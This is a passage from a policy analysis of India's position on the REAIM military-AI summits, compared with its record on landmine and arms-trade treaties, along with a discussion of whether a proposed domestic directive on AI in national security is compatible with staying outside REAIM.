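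India's position on landmines is a closer precedent. India has stayed outside the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but it accepts the CCW's protocol on mines, which it values for taking into account the defence needs of states with long borders. It also observes a moratorium on exporting mines. Its position on the Arms Trade Treaty is similar. It abstains on the annual resolution and maintains that its national export controls already meet the treaty's objectives. India has approached REAIM in much the same way. Weeks after A Coruña, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament that India was committed to the responsible use of military AI, and pointed to its national framework, News On AIR (2026) reported. India also presented this framework, ETAI, at a side event in Geneva in June.

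Critics answer that India loses influence by waiting while the norms are still forming. The eleven guiding principles support their argument, because India helped to shape them while it held the chair. CENJOWS, an Indian think tank on joint warfare, described the government's approach after the Seoul summit as "wait and watch", and it is hard to see what India has gained by continuing this approach through another summit. Some Indian experts also sound more urgent than their government. At a security forum in Beijing in September 2026, Sujan Chinoy said that AI was reducing the time for military decisions and creating vulnerabilities that urgently required global norms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026). A state that agrees with him has less reason to wait, though he was not criticising India's position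 on REAIM.

The record at the General Assembly partly supports those who defend India's approach. India withheld its support for two years, and the sponsors then tried to meet its concerns. India also loses less by staying out of REAIM than it did in 2024, because the list of endorsers has shrunk and the latest one includes neither the United States nor China.

On balance, India's abstention is easier to defend for autonomous weapons than for other military AI. India has a seat and a veto in the talks that will draft rules on those weapons. It has no equivalent for decision-support software. RSIS observes that UN exchanges on that subject have so far produced no specific points of agreement. REAIM is one of the few places where governments could work out how to test such software or how far a commander should rely on it. India has used these systems in combat and has a framework for evaluating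 them, so it would have more to contribute than most of the states that signed.

### Whether Patil's directive fits with staying outside REAIM

Patil has not discussed how his proposed central directive on AI in national security would relate to REAIM, but judging from the two sets of documents, they appear compatible. A state can regulate its own agencies without first endorsing a summit declaration, and India's insistence on national jurisdiction gives it a good reason to write domestic rules first. The directive would mainly govern police and intelligence work, which REAIM does not cover.

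India's objection to human rights law need not be an obstacle either, because the objection concerns armed conflict. Patil wants proportionate limits on surveillance, and most of the surveillance he describes is ordinary policing. Policing is harder to separate from armed conflict when soldiers carry out internal security duties, perhaps with the same cameras and software they use on the border. A directive would have to specify which rules apply to those duties.

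The harder problem is credibility, because India asks other governments to accept its national framework, ETAI, as evidence of responsible conduct, but ETAI is not binding and covers only the armed forces. A directive with legal force and independent inspection would help India explain why it has not signed voluntary international commitments. If the directive turned out to be another set of voluntary principles, India would be relying on the same kind of commitment it has declined to make internationally.
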